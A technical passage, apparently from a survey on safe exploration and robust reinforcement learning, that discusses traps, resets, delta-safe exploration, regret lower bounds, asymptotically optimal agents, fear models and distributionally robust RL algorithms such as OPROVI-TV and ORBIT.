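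$$2 = \|P - Q\|_1 \le \|P - \hat{P}\|_1 + \|\hat{P} - Q\|_1.$$

The estimate is therefore off by at least 1 under one of the two kernels. The operator can't tell which, because both kernels give his observations the same probability. If he gives each outcome a probability of one half, his estimate is off by exactly 1 under both kernels.

A cleverer way of exploring doesn't help. Suppose a separate coin toss decides how each trap's light behaves. When the machine's life ends, at least one result is still unknown, so the largest error in the operator's table is 1 or more with probability at least one half. With ten traps, at least nine results are unknown, and the probability that every row's error is below 1 is at most 1 in 512. These bounds hold however long the machine runs, so no single trajectory can guarantee uniform accuracy in an environment like this.

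Cohen and Hutter wrote that uniform knowledge requires observing every failure state. This understates their case, since one agent cannot observe two permanent failures. But the transition probabilities it would miss describe what happens inside a trap, and a robust planner does not need those.

The rows that lead into the traps matter more, and a single lifetime provides little evidence about them because it contains at most one breakdown. Suppose the machine breaks on its twentieth fast step. The obvious estimate of the risk is 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0013 to 0.18. Running fast is clearly right at some risks in that range and clearly wrong at others. The operator also gets this estimate only after the machine has broken, when he can no longer use it.

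### What a reset stands for

If the operator gets a new machine at the start of each episode, he can let one seize and the next burn out, so the two-trap argument no longer applies. But each machine can still break down only once. Estimating a risk of 0.05 to within 20% takes about 96 breakdowns, so he needs about 96 machines and 1,920 fast steps.

A simulator is easy to restart, but its builders choose how often the simulated machine breaks. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many real tasks are too intricate to simulate reliably, and that a fatal mistake is unacceptable when the agent is controlling a spaceship or performing surgery. Outside a simulator, a reset stands for whatever restores the starting situation, such as a repair crew, a replacement machine or, for a surgeon, another patient. The usual theory treats all of these alike and counts only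 the reward lost before the episode ends as the harm from a failure.

Some researchers count the resets instead of taking them for granted. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers mistakes that a robot can't correct but an operator can, at some expense. It judges a learner by how much reward it loses and how often it needs a reset, compared with the best policy that never uses one. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) shows how to build algorithms whose lost reward and number of resets both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If resets grew with the square root of the number of episodes, 10,000 episodes would need about 100 resets and a million would need about 1,000. The share of episodes with a reset would fall towards zero, but the total would keep rising. This is useful when somebody can set a fallen robot upright,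 but it doesn't help when a failure can't be repaired.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent without resets can still explore if it stays where it can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a definition of safety. Their agent has a belief $\beta$, which is a probability distribution over kernels. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and at a random time $T$ somebody recalls it. Let $S_T$ be the state it has reached by then. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

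$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[\, \Pr\left(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ to } s_0\right) \right] \ge \delta.$$

The recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, which means after roughly 20 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$. Suppose Working is home, and the operator knows that fast running has a risk $p$. If he always runs the machine fast, it is still working at the recall with probability

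$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)},$$

which is 0.51 at $p = 0.05$. A safety level of 0.95 permits constant fast running only up to a risk of about 0.0028. A planner who simply maximises discounted reward accepts risks up to 0.035, where the safety level is 0.6.

The guarantee covers only the moment of recall, and a machine that is never recalled will still eventually break if it faces any constant risk of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm also treats the agent's current state as home each time it plans, so the permitted risk resets at every step.

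Moldovan and Abbeel reject some simpler definitions of safety. A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent uses them. At a risk of 0.05, one fast step followed by slow running is 0.95-safe, but running fast all the time is not. Planning with the average kernel isn't enough either. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. The agent has an even chance of never getting out, but under the average kernel each push opens the door half the time, so eventual escape seems certain. It also isn't enough that every possible kernel contains some way home. If the way back is on the left in one kernel and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is final, the agent may have no good way to choose.

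Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof encodes 3SAT, a standard logic problem, as an agent's journey home. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause needs at least one of its three conditions to hold. For each clause, the agent chooses one of three states to pass through, one for each condition, and it can move on only if that condition is true. The agent believes every assignment is equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

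To get a problem they can solve, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the belief with its average kernel $\bar{P}$ and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. They add the (negative) quantity

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[ \min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right) \right]$$

to the reward at each pair. They prove that the resulting value is never higher than the true average over the belief, provided that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 under every kernel, as the probability of getting home does. The penalty is for ignorance alone. If the agent knows that an action has a 5% risk, $\sigma$ is 0 and the risk is already part of $\bar{P}$.

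The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of reaching home from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that collects the most new information while keeping the penalised chance of return above $\delta$. Each step is an ordinary linear program. The agent takes one action, updates its belief and plans again.

The drawback is extra caution. Suppose the door is unlocked with probability 0.8. Each push adds a penalty of $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, and the agent needs 1.25 pushes on average under the average kernel, so the calculated chance of getting home is $1 - 1.25 \times 0.32 = 0.6$. The calculation doubles the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two for a path in one of their test worlds.

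In these test worlds, each square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. On randomly generated grids, adding the safety constraint increased the share of the map the agent explored, because agents without it soon dropped into a pit and stayed there. A second test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table gives the reduction in the entropy of the rover's height model, a measure of how much it learned in 15,000 steps.

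| Safety level $\delta$ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The unconstrained rover got stuck in a crater early on. A rover that applied the constraint at 0.98 to the average kernel, without the penalty, did just as badly. These results come from one stretch of terrain, but they suggest that safety doesn't always slow learning, because an agent stuck in a crater can't learn what lies beyond it.

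The rover learned about craters without falling into them because it could measure heights from a distance and knew in advance how a slope determines whether a move succeeds. Moldovan and Abbeel regard learning about state-action pairs before visiting them as critical for safety, so they allow beliefs that link different pairs. Most of the theory in the earlier sections estimates each pair from its own visits, which makes it seem necessary to observe every failure. Moldovan and Abbeel also considered Nilim and El Ghaoui's robust method, but concluded that it seemed impossible to use it to constrain safety while pursuing a separate goal of exploration.

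The required belief is a strong assumption. *On Reward Structures* objects that detailed prior knowledge of all possible environments conflicts with the idea of a learner that starts out ignorant, and that an agent which avoids anything risky in any of them is too conservative. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) similarly guarantees that the agent can return, with less computation. It still needs a starting set of points known to be safe, actions with predictable results, and a safety measure that varies smoothly enough for the agent to infer it from nearby points. Its method is guaranteed to explore everything the agent can safely reach, but anything beyond that remains unknown, so it falls short of uniform accuracy.

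### Why no learner can promise low regret

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. They say an agent has learned its environment if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $n$, so that its average regret per step goes to zero.

Kosoy gives an example in which no agent can guarantee this. In one environment, action $a$ earns 1 at every step and action $b$ leads to a trap where the agent earns 0 forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent's first action is $a$. The agent has no data yet, so $x$ is the same in both environments. Over $n$ steps, it loses about $(1-x)n$ on average in the first environment and about $xn$ in the second. One of these is at least $n/2$. The agent learns which environment it is in after one step,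 but by then it may already be in the trap.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes a similar example from a 2005 book by Hutter and concludes that low regret requires an environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untested action might lead to either one, so the agent can't neglect it or risk trying it.

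A known safe action makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose the operator knows that slow running earns 0.6 per step forever, while fast running either never breaks the machine or breaks it at once. Never trying fast running loses him 0.4 per step if the machine would have survived, and trying it loses him 0.6 per step if the machine breaks; otherwise he loses nothing. He minimizes his worst-case expected loss by trying it with probability 0.4. He then loses 0.24 per step on average in either case, so his total expected loss over $n$ steps is still proportional to $n$.

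But low regret and avoiding failure are different aims. The operator who never tries fast running is certain to keep his machine, but his regret may be as high as 0.4 per step. The impossibility result applies to learners guaranteed to do nearly as well as someone who knew the environment from the start, and robust planning doesn't provide that guarantee.

Theorists who want this guarantee have to add an assumption or change the definition of regret. Many assume resets or a communicating process. Others redefine regret to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, since all its actions are equally good. Still others assume enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe or, like Kosoy and Plaut and colleagues, give the agent a mentor to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets the agent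 abstain instead of asking a mentor. Its cautious algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even though an action can be arbitrarily harmful, as long as the situations come from a fixed distribution. But this is a bandit problem, in which one round's action doesn't determine the next round's situation, so the result doesn't cover failures that persist, such as a broken machine.

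### States that nobody can reach

A process may also fail to be communicating because its list of states includes some that are impossible. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the taxi problem from the previous section as an example. A common version lists all 500 combinations of cab position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of these states can never occur from any starting position.

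These states confuse optimistic algorithms. UCRL, which is optimistic in the same way as R-max, keeps looking for a way to reach them. In the taxi problem its regret went on growing in proportion to time. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, stops looking once it has tried hard enough. At step $t$, it assumes that a state-action pair can't lead to any unvisited state if it has tried that pair more than about

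$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{SA}}$$

times. With 400 pairs this is 50 tries after a million steps and 500 tries after 100 million. The threshold keeps rising, so TUCRL periodically reopens the question for pairs it had dismissed. It has to do this because, as the section on samples explained, no number of tries proves a transition impossible. Fifty tries rule out only probabilities above about 6%.

TUCRL's regret grows with the square root of time and depends on the reachable states rather than the full list of states. Before that rate sets in, the bound allows full losses for on the order of $D^2S^3A$ steps, where $D$ is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one reachable state to another by the quickest route. For 100 states, 4 actions and a $D$ of 20, this is 1.6 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. TUCRL did much better than that in experiments. It learned the taxi problem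 with the impossible states included about as well as UCRL did with them removed.

Fruit and colleagues also prove that the periodic retesting is unavoidable. In their example, an agent can either stay where it is and earn 1/2 per step, or try for a better state that earns 1 per step. A try succeeds with unknown probability $\varepsilon$, which may be 0. They show that no algorithm can do both of these things:

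- for every positive $\varepsilon$, get its regret below a sixth of the elapsed time within a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$;
- if $\varepsilon$ is 0, keep its regret down to a power of the logarithm of time.

Tries are wasted if $\varepsilon$ is 0, so an agent whose regret must grow only as $\ln n$ can make only about $\ln n$ of them in $n$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent needs around 100 tries to succeed once, which would take $e^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{43}$. An agent that makes $\sqrt{n}$ tries makes 100 of them in 10,000 steps.

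The TUCRL paper assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This rules out traps, although the paper's title might suggest that it solves them. The agent will never enter the remaining states, so failing to model them does no harm. The machine violates this assumption if Broken is reachable from Working. An agent near a trap can't keep retesting its options as TUCRL must.

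### Agents that must try everything

Low regret is unattainable when there are traps, so one could set a weaker requirement. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine a much weaker one and find that it still leads to disaster.

The environments needn't be MDPs. The next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, the environment never restarts, and the only restriction is that a computer could calculate the probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, as do values after scaling. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best possible value from its current position and the value of its own policy goes to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time goes to 0. An agent in a trap can meet either standard,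 because even the best policy does no better from inside the trap.

The theorem assumes that the true environment satisfies a condition called No Heaven, under which no sequence of actions brings the value arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean nearly maximal rewards from then on. The machine satisfies this condition if the risk of fast running is 0.05, since the best value on this scale is then 0.6. The theorem is that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and No Heaven holds, then any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

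An event stays accessible if some kind of situation that a computer can recognise keeps recurring forever, and a single computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps each time the situation occurs, has more than a fixed positive chance $\varepsilon$ of causing the event. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

The proof resembles the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose the agent tries some course of action 99 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the hundredth try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it would never make the hundredth try in the second environment either. Its value there would stay below the best possible forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. So the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely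 often, as long as it keeps getting the chance. If one of these destroys the agent with probability above $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent survives $j$ separate tries with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^j$, which goes to zero as $j$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 5% after 300 tries.

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the agent's own destruction. The agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction, and they call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated". They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, as for a person, this would be a huge loss of capacity, because even a pen gives somebody the means to do harm. They accept that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, or between an agent that somebody has locked up and one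 that has permanently fenced off a cliff.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, since either the event happens or the situations that give access to it stop making up a positive share of the agent's time. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, two weak and one strong, try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. In a simulated grid with traps, they explored until they fell into one.

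The theorem doesn't indicate how long any of this takes. It also assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment. In an MDP with a fixed list of states, an action's effect can't change on the hundredth try, because the next state can't depend on how many tries came before. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that only has to do well in MDPs of this kind, although Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs are also known to fall into traps. The proof also doesn't cover an agent whose prior knowledge rules out the environments in which it could reach heaven.

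Most importantly, it doesn't apply to agents that are content to remain ignorant. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs. One action always earns 1/2. The other earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 at every step after it, but the agent believes there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the outset, a single test is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After an unsuccessful test at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the date will ever come at about 1%. Another test would lower the expected value to at most 0.455, so the agent never tests again, even if the other action later starts earning 1 at every step. One of the three authors says he realised that asymptotic optimality was not for him when, as a child, he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and never found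 out.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if an agent insists on eventually finding the best policy, any failure that stays accessible will happen. This comes close to proving Cohen and Hutter's claim about failure states, but it doesn't cover a robust planner that refuses an untested action because the worst case is bad, since that planner no longer insists on finding the best policy.

### Failures that the agent forgets

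All the agents so far keep their records, so an agent that has counted one breakdown in its table will always have evidence that breakdowns are possible. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that this no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, as it must when there are too many states to list.

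Their example is the deep Q-network (DQN), a network that estimates the long-term value of each action and keeps training on stored experience. As the agent learns to avoid catastrophes, they disappear from its new data. If it stores only recent experience, they soon disappear from its stored data too. Storing all its experience only delays this. Suppose the agent has 100 catastrophes early on and none in the next ten million steps. If it trains on 32 stored steps at a time, it sees a catastrophe about once every 3,000 updates. The network's estimates for those states drift, the policy drifts with them, and the agent fails again. The agent therefore has to keep seeing failure states, even after it has seen each of them once.

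Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. It should move right when below a certain point and left when above it. A DQN learned this quickly, but with more training it began always going right. On Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

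Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is near. When a catastrophe occurs, the agent stores the last few states before it in a separate danger buffer that it never empties. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so failures still influence training when they are rare. The agent subtracts the estimated probability, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the value it is learning.

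This changes the objective, but only a little if the best policy mostly avoids danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, using an accurate fear model lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$, which Lipton and colleagues used on Adventure Seeker, a share of 1% allows a loss of 0.4, so the guarantee is weak unless the best policy almost never enters dangerous states. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which they used on Atari games, the same share allows a loss of 0.005.

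On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, such agents also did far better than plain DQNs if the danger buffer held the last 20 states before a failure. With a shorter warning, the fear model sometimes detected the danger too late to save the pole. Simply replaying catastrophes more often did not help. The fear model improved scores in all three Atari games, but its effect on safety was mixed. In Seaquest, the agent died about as often as before. These experiments used small networks and simple games from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, so they show that forgetting can happen but not how often it happens in later systems.

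Researchers have continued to use fear as a training signal. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) cites work that turns a fear-based reward into a barrier around dangerous states, and other work that combines a "fear field" with a shield that blocks unsafe actions. Lipton and colleagues' version needs little prior knowledge, since the agent only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. But its danger buffer starts empty, and the operator of an irreplaceable machine would have to lose the machine to add the first example.

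## Learning a robust policy by trial and error in a training environment

An operator who can't risk losing his machine can practise on a simulator, or on spare machines in a workshop. But the machine on the factory floor may behave differently, so he needs a plan that still works if it does. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. Their agent acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps in a training environment with kernel $P^*$, and collects no other data. They judge each policy it uses by its robust value, with total variation balls of radius $\rho$ around $P^*$ as the uncertainty set.

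The agent's regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy it used. A breakdown during training adds no regret in itself, because regret grows only when the agent chooses a policy that would do badly in the worst deployment.

Most earlier guarantees for learning robust policies required either a generative model or a fixed dataset that already covered the states that matter in deployment. Wang and Zou (2021) and Badrinath and Kalathil (2021) let the agent learn by acting but assumed it already had a policy that explored well enough.

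Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) describe *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* as the first attempt at learning in robust MDPs. In their setting, however, the adversary is already active while the agent learns. Some state-action pairs have fixed transition probabilities. At the others, the probabilities can change arbitrarily within a known uncertainty set, and the agent doesn't know which pairs these are. It starts by treating every pair as fixed. At each pair, it compares the value it predicted for the next state with the value of the states that followed. If the total shortfall is too large to be due to chance, it plans for the worst case at that pair from then on. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it would if no pair were adversarial.

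This agent protects itself against a danger only after the danger has done some harm. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the published threshold is so conservative that no state-action pair can fail the test before about 100,000 tries. Lu and colleagues' agent doesn't get even this late warning, because the harmful transition kernel appears only after training.

### A failure that never happens in training

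Lu and colleagues prove that learning can be impossible in this setting, using an example with two states and three steps. We can picture it as a machine that earns 1 for each step it is Working and 0 for each step it is Broken. The machine starts each episode Working, and in the training environment a working machine never breaks. A broken machine has two repair buttons, one that repairs it with probability $p$ and another that repairs it with a smaller probability $q$, but the operator doesn't know which is which. The radius $\rho$ is no larger than $q$.

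The robust values follow by working backwards from the last step.

1. At step 3, Working is worth 1 and Broken is worth 0.
2. At step 2, nature can break a working machine with probability $\rho$, so Working is worth $1 + (1-\rho)$. Nature can also lower the chance of a repair by $\rho$, so Broken is worth $p - \rho$ with the right button and $q - \rho$ with the wrong one.
3. At step 1, nature again breaks the machine with probability $\rho$. With the right button, the whole episode is worth

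$$1 + (1-\rho)(2-\rho) + \rho\,(p-\rho).$$

Pressing the wrong button replaces $p$ with $q$, so the difference is $\rho(p-q)$. For $\rho = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the right button gives 2.79 and the wrong one gives 2.71, a difference of 0.08.

The operator never sees a broken machine in the workshop, so his data are the same whichever button is right. Let $x$ be the probability that his policy presses the first button. He loses $0.08(1-x)$ per episode on average if the first button is right, and $0.08x$ if the second is. One of these losses is at least 0.04. The argument is the same as for the two traps in the previous section, except that more practice doesn't help here, so after a million episodes his regret is at least 40,000 in one of the two cases.

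In general, the regret is at least $\rho(p-q)K/2$. Lu and colleagues join $H$ copies of the example into one long episode, which gives a lower bound of order $\rho H K$. The average regret per episode does not approach zero, so the agent never learns a nearly optimal robust policy.

With a generative model, the same problem is easy. The operator could ask for five samples of pressing the first button on a broken machine. If he went by the majority of the results, he would pick the right button more than 99% of the time.

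Lu and colleagues call this difficulty the curse of support shift. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, and here the worst kernel's support includes an outcome that the training kernel's does not. Total variation balls allow this. They were attractive for planning from a record without failures because they can include unseen breakdowns, but this also means that a robust policy may depend on states that the agent can't visit in training. Much of the earlier theory defined total variation in a way that ruled out new outcomes, and Lu and colleagues drop that restriction.

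A tiny chance of breaking in the workshop would hardly help. Suppose a machine breaks there with probability $2^{-H}$ at the one step where the buttons matter. With $H = 20$, the operator waits about a million episodes on average for one chance to try a button, and with $H = 40$, about a trillion. Reward-free exploration could ignore a state this rare, but here nature can raise its probability from one in a million to one in ten.

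### What the worst case needs to know about unseen states

To find out when training data are enough, Lu and colleagues rewrite the worst-case expectation in the robust Bellman recursion. Let $P$ be the training distribution over next states and $V$ the value of each state. The worst expected value within total variation distance $\rho$ is

$$\max_{\eta}\; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\min(V, \eta)\right] - \rho\left(\eta - \min_{s} V(s)\right) \Big\},$$

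where the cutoff $\eta$ runs from the lowest value of any state up to $H$. (The paper writes the formula slightly differently, but the two forms are equal.)

To see why, pick any cutoff $\eta$ and reduce every value above it to $\eta$, which cannot raise the expectation. The reduced values all lie between $\min V$ and $\eta$, so moving $\rho$ of probability can lower their average by at most $\rho(\eta - \min V)$. The expression in braces is therefore a lower bound on the worst case for every cutoff. In the worst case, $\rho$ of probability moves from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state of all. If $\eta$ is the value of the last state from which probability is taken, the expression equals the worst case exactly.

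The first term is an average over next states that occur in training, so the agent can estimate it from training data. States it has never visited enter only through the minimum, $\min_s V(s)$.

Knowing this minimum is not always enough. In the example, the operator could know that a broken machine is worth 0.8 if he presses the right button without knowing which button that is. Knowing the minimum is enough when it is zero, because rewards can't be negative. If the best policy earns nothing from a state, every other policy also earns nothing from it, so all actions there are equally good.

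If the minimum is zero, the formula becomes

$$\max_{\eta}\; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\min(V,\eta)\right] - \rho\,\eta \Big\},$$

which depends on unseen states no longer. Nature sends all the probability it can move to the worthless state and leaves the other unseen states alone. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, show that when such worthless states are permanent, the worst kernel never makes any other state more likely than it was in training. A state that is rare in training then stays rare, and the agent can again afford to know little about it.

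Suppose we add to the example a third state, Scrapped, which is permanent, earns nothing and never occurs in the workshop. At step 1, nature now does more harm by scrapping the machine than by breaking it, because a broken machine might be repaired. The episode is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 2.71$ whichever button the operator would press, so he has no regret, although he knows as little about the buttons as before.

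The drawback is that his plan is now more pessimistic. The best guaranteed value has dropped from 2.79 to 2.71, and finding the right button would no longer raise it. If the machines on the factory floor turn out to be repairable, that button would still earn him 0.08 more per episode.

### Fail states and OPROVI-TV

Liu and Xu, in work from the same year, guarantee that a worthless state exists by assuming fail states, which have no reward and from which the training kernel leads only to other fail states. Permanently Broken is a fail state, so the original machine example satisfies this assumption even if no machine ever breaks in the workshop.

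Lu and colleagues make a weaker assumption, called vanishing minimal value, that the best robust value from at least one starting state is zero. That state may be recoverable in training, provided that the worst-case transition probabilities rule out recovery. For example, if each button repairs a broken machine with probability at most 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the worst case contains no repairs, so Broken is worth zero on the last repairable step.

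Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, repeats four steps in each episode.

1. From its counts so far, the agent estimates the training kernel.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes an upper and a lower estimate of the robust value of each state-action pair. It uses the formula with the minimum set to zero. To the upper estimate it adds a bonus that is larger for pairs it has seldom tried, and from the lower estimate it subtracts the same amount.
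3. It reduces any upper estimate above $\min\{H, 1/\rho\}$ to that limit. Nature can send the agent to the worthless state with probability $\rho$ at each step, so the agent can expect to collect rewards for at most about $1/\rho$ steps.
4. In each state it takes the action with the highest upper estimate, and it adds the resulting transitions to its counts.

So the agent is pessimistic about how deployment may differ from training, but optimistic about what it hasn't yet learned about the training environment. The lower estimates affect its choice of action only indirectly, by helping to set the size of the bonus.

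The number of episodes it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value is of order

$$\frac{\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\, H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a permitted loss of 0.2, this is 80 million episodes at $\rho = 0$ and 40 million at $\rho = 0.1$. Lu and colleagues point out that the rate has the same form as the best possible one with a generative model. As with that rate, the saving comes partly from measuring the loss in absolute terms.

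OPROVI-TV does not avoid failures in training. It doesn't require the user to specify which state is worthless, so it treats every untried state-action pair as potentially valuable, including waiting beside a broken machine. If the workshop allows breakdowns, the agent will seek them out for the same reason that R-max uses the hammer. An operator who knows that Broken is worthless could enter that value and prevent some breakdowns. Under the assumption, the agent doesn't need to see failures that can't happen in training, but with the standard algorithm it still explores those that can.

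### When one failure differs from another

Knowing that a failure is worth zero can replace observing it, which is what matters for Cohen and Hutter's objection. The operator can plan against a permanently broken machine without having seen one, even if he knows nothing about how often machines will break on the factory floor beyond the limit set by $\rho$. This knowledge can fully replace observation only if all failures are alike, with none recoverable and none worse than another.

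If a failure is recoverable, the agent can learn how to respond to it, as with the repair buttons. The theorem still holds if there is also a permanent failure worth zero, but only because the worst case is then always the permanent failure. The resulting plan has a valid guarantee but may contain no useful instructions for recoverable failures.

If some failures are worse than others, the operator has to know how bad the worst one is. Suppose he gives Broken a value of zero, but on the factory floor the machine can also catch fire and damage the building. Fire is then worth less than zero, so his lower bound is too high. He can fix this by widening the reward scale so that fire has a value of zero, but learning then takes more episodes, as it did with rare disasters in reward-free exploration.

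Modellers can also add a worthless state deliberately. Lu and colleagues do this for a shop that orders stock under uncertain demand. The model's state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for goods. If the backlog passes a threshold, the shop enters a permanent fail state with the highest possible cost, and the model stops tracking what happens. OPROVI-TV can then learn an ordering policy from simulated demand in a number of episodes that doesn't depend on how large demand can get. A real shop can often recover from a large backlog, but the model leaves out that recovery, so the shop can't use it to learn how to recover.

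### Requiring training to reach the states that matter

He, Liu, Xu and colleagues replace the assumption about failures with one about the training environment. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in the state under the worst kernel by the probability of being there in training. The largest of these ratios, $C$, measures how much deployment can depend on states that the agent rarely sees in training. Without uncertainty, $C$ is 1. It is infinite in the two-button example and about 100,000 in the 20-step variant, where a machine breaks in training with probability $2^{-20}$.

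Their algorithm, ORBIT, also combines robust planning with a bonus for rarely tried pairs. It has guarantees for total variation, Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets whenever $C$ is finite. They also prove that any algorithm's regret must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{CK}$ in some problems. In their hardest examples, $C$ grows exponentially with the number of actions.

A small $C$ means that every state that matters in deployment also comes up reasonably often in training. When the agent can recover from failures, this is close to what Cohen and Hutter say uniform knowledge requires. But the ratio also counts states where there is nothing to learn. If machines never break in the workshop and a breakdown on the factory floor is permanent, $C$ is infinite for a total variation set, yet OPROVI-TV can easily learn the problem. So neither assumption covers every case the other does.

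In one test, with six states and ten actions, He and colleagues made an important state progressively harder to reach in training, which raised $C$. As $C$ rose, the policy ORBIT learned fell further behind the best one. In another small problem, the ordinary policy's reward fell sharply as the test environment moved away from the training one, and all the robust policies beat it once the shift passed 0.6 on their scale. On Frozen Lake, a standard test in which the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole, ORBIT's policies did better than the ordinary one in most cases.

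### Whether other uncertainty sets avoid the problem

As these papers define them, Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets exclude any next state that is impossible in training. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) argues that rarely visited states therefore cause no trouble with these sets. It gives an algorithm whose guarantee needs neither fail states nor a limit on $C$. The table compares the numbers of episodes, omitting constants and logarithms. $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in training.

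| Source | Set | Assumption | Episodes for a loss of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Total variation | Some state is worth zero | $\min\{H,1/\rho\}H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| He and colleagues | Total variation | $C$ is limited | $C S^3 A H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| He and colleagues | Chi-square | $C$ is limited | $(1+\sqrt{\rho})^2\, C S^3 A H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Chi-square | None stated | $(1+\rho) H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
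| Ghosh and colleagues | Kullback-Leibler | $P_{\min}$ is positive | $e^{2H^2} H^4SA/(P_{\min}\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

The Kullback-Leibler rate is of little use for long episodes, because the factor $e^{2H^2}$ alone is about $10^{347}$ at 20 steps. The chi-square rate looks much better, and there is some reason to believe it over a single step. A chi-square ball of radius 1 can raise a probability of one in a million only to about one in a thousand, whereas a total variation ball of radius 0.1 can raise it to one in ten.

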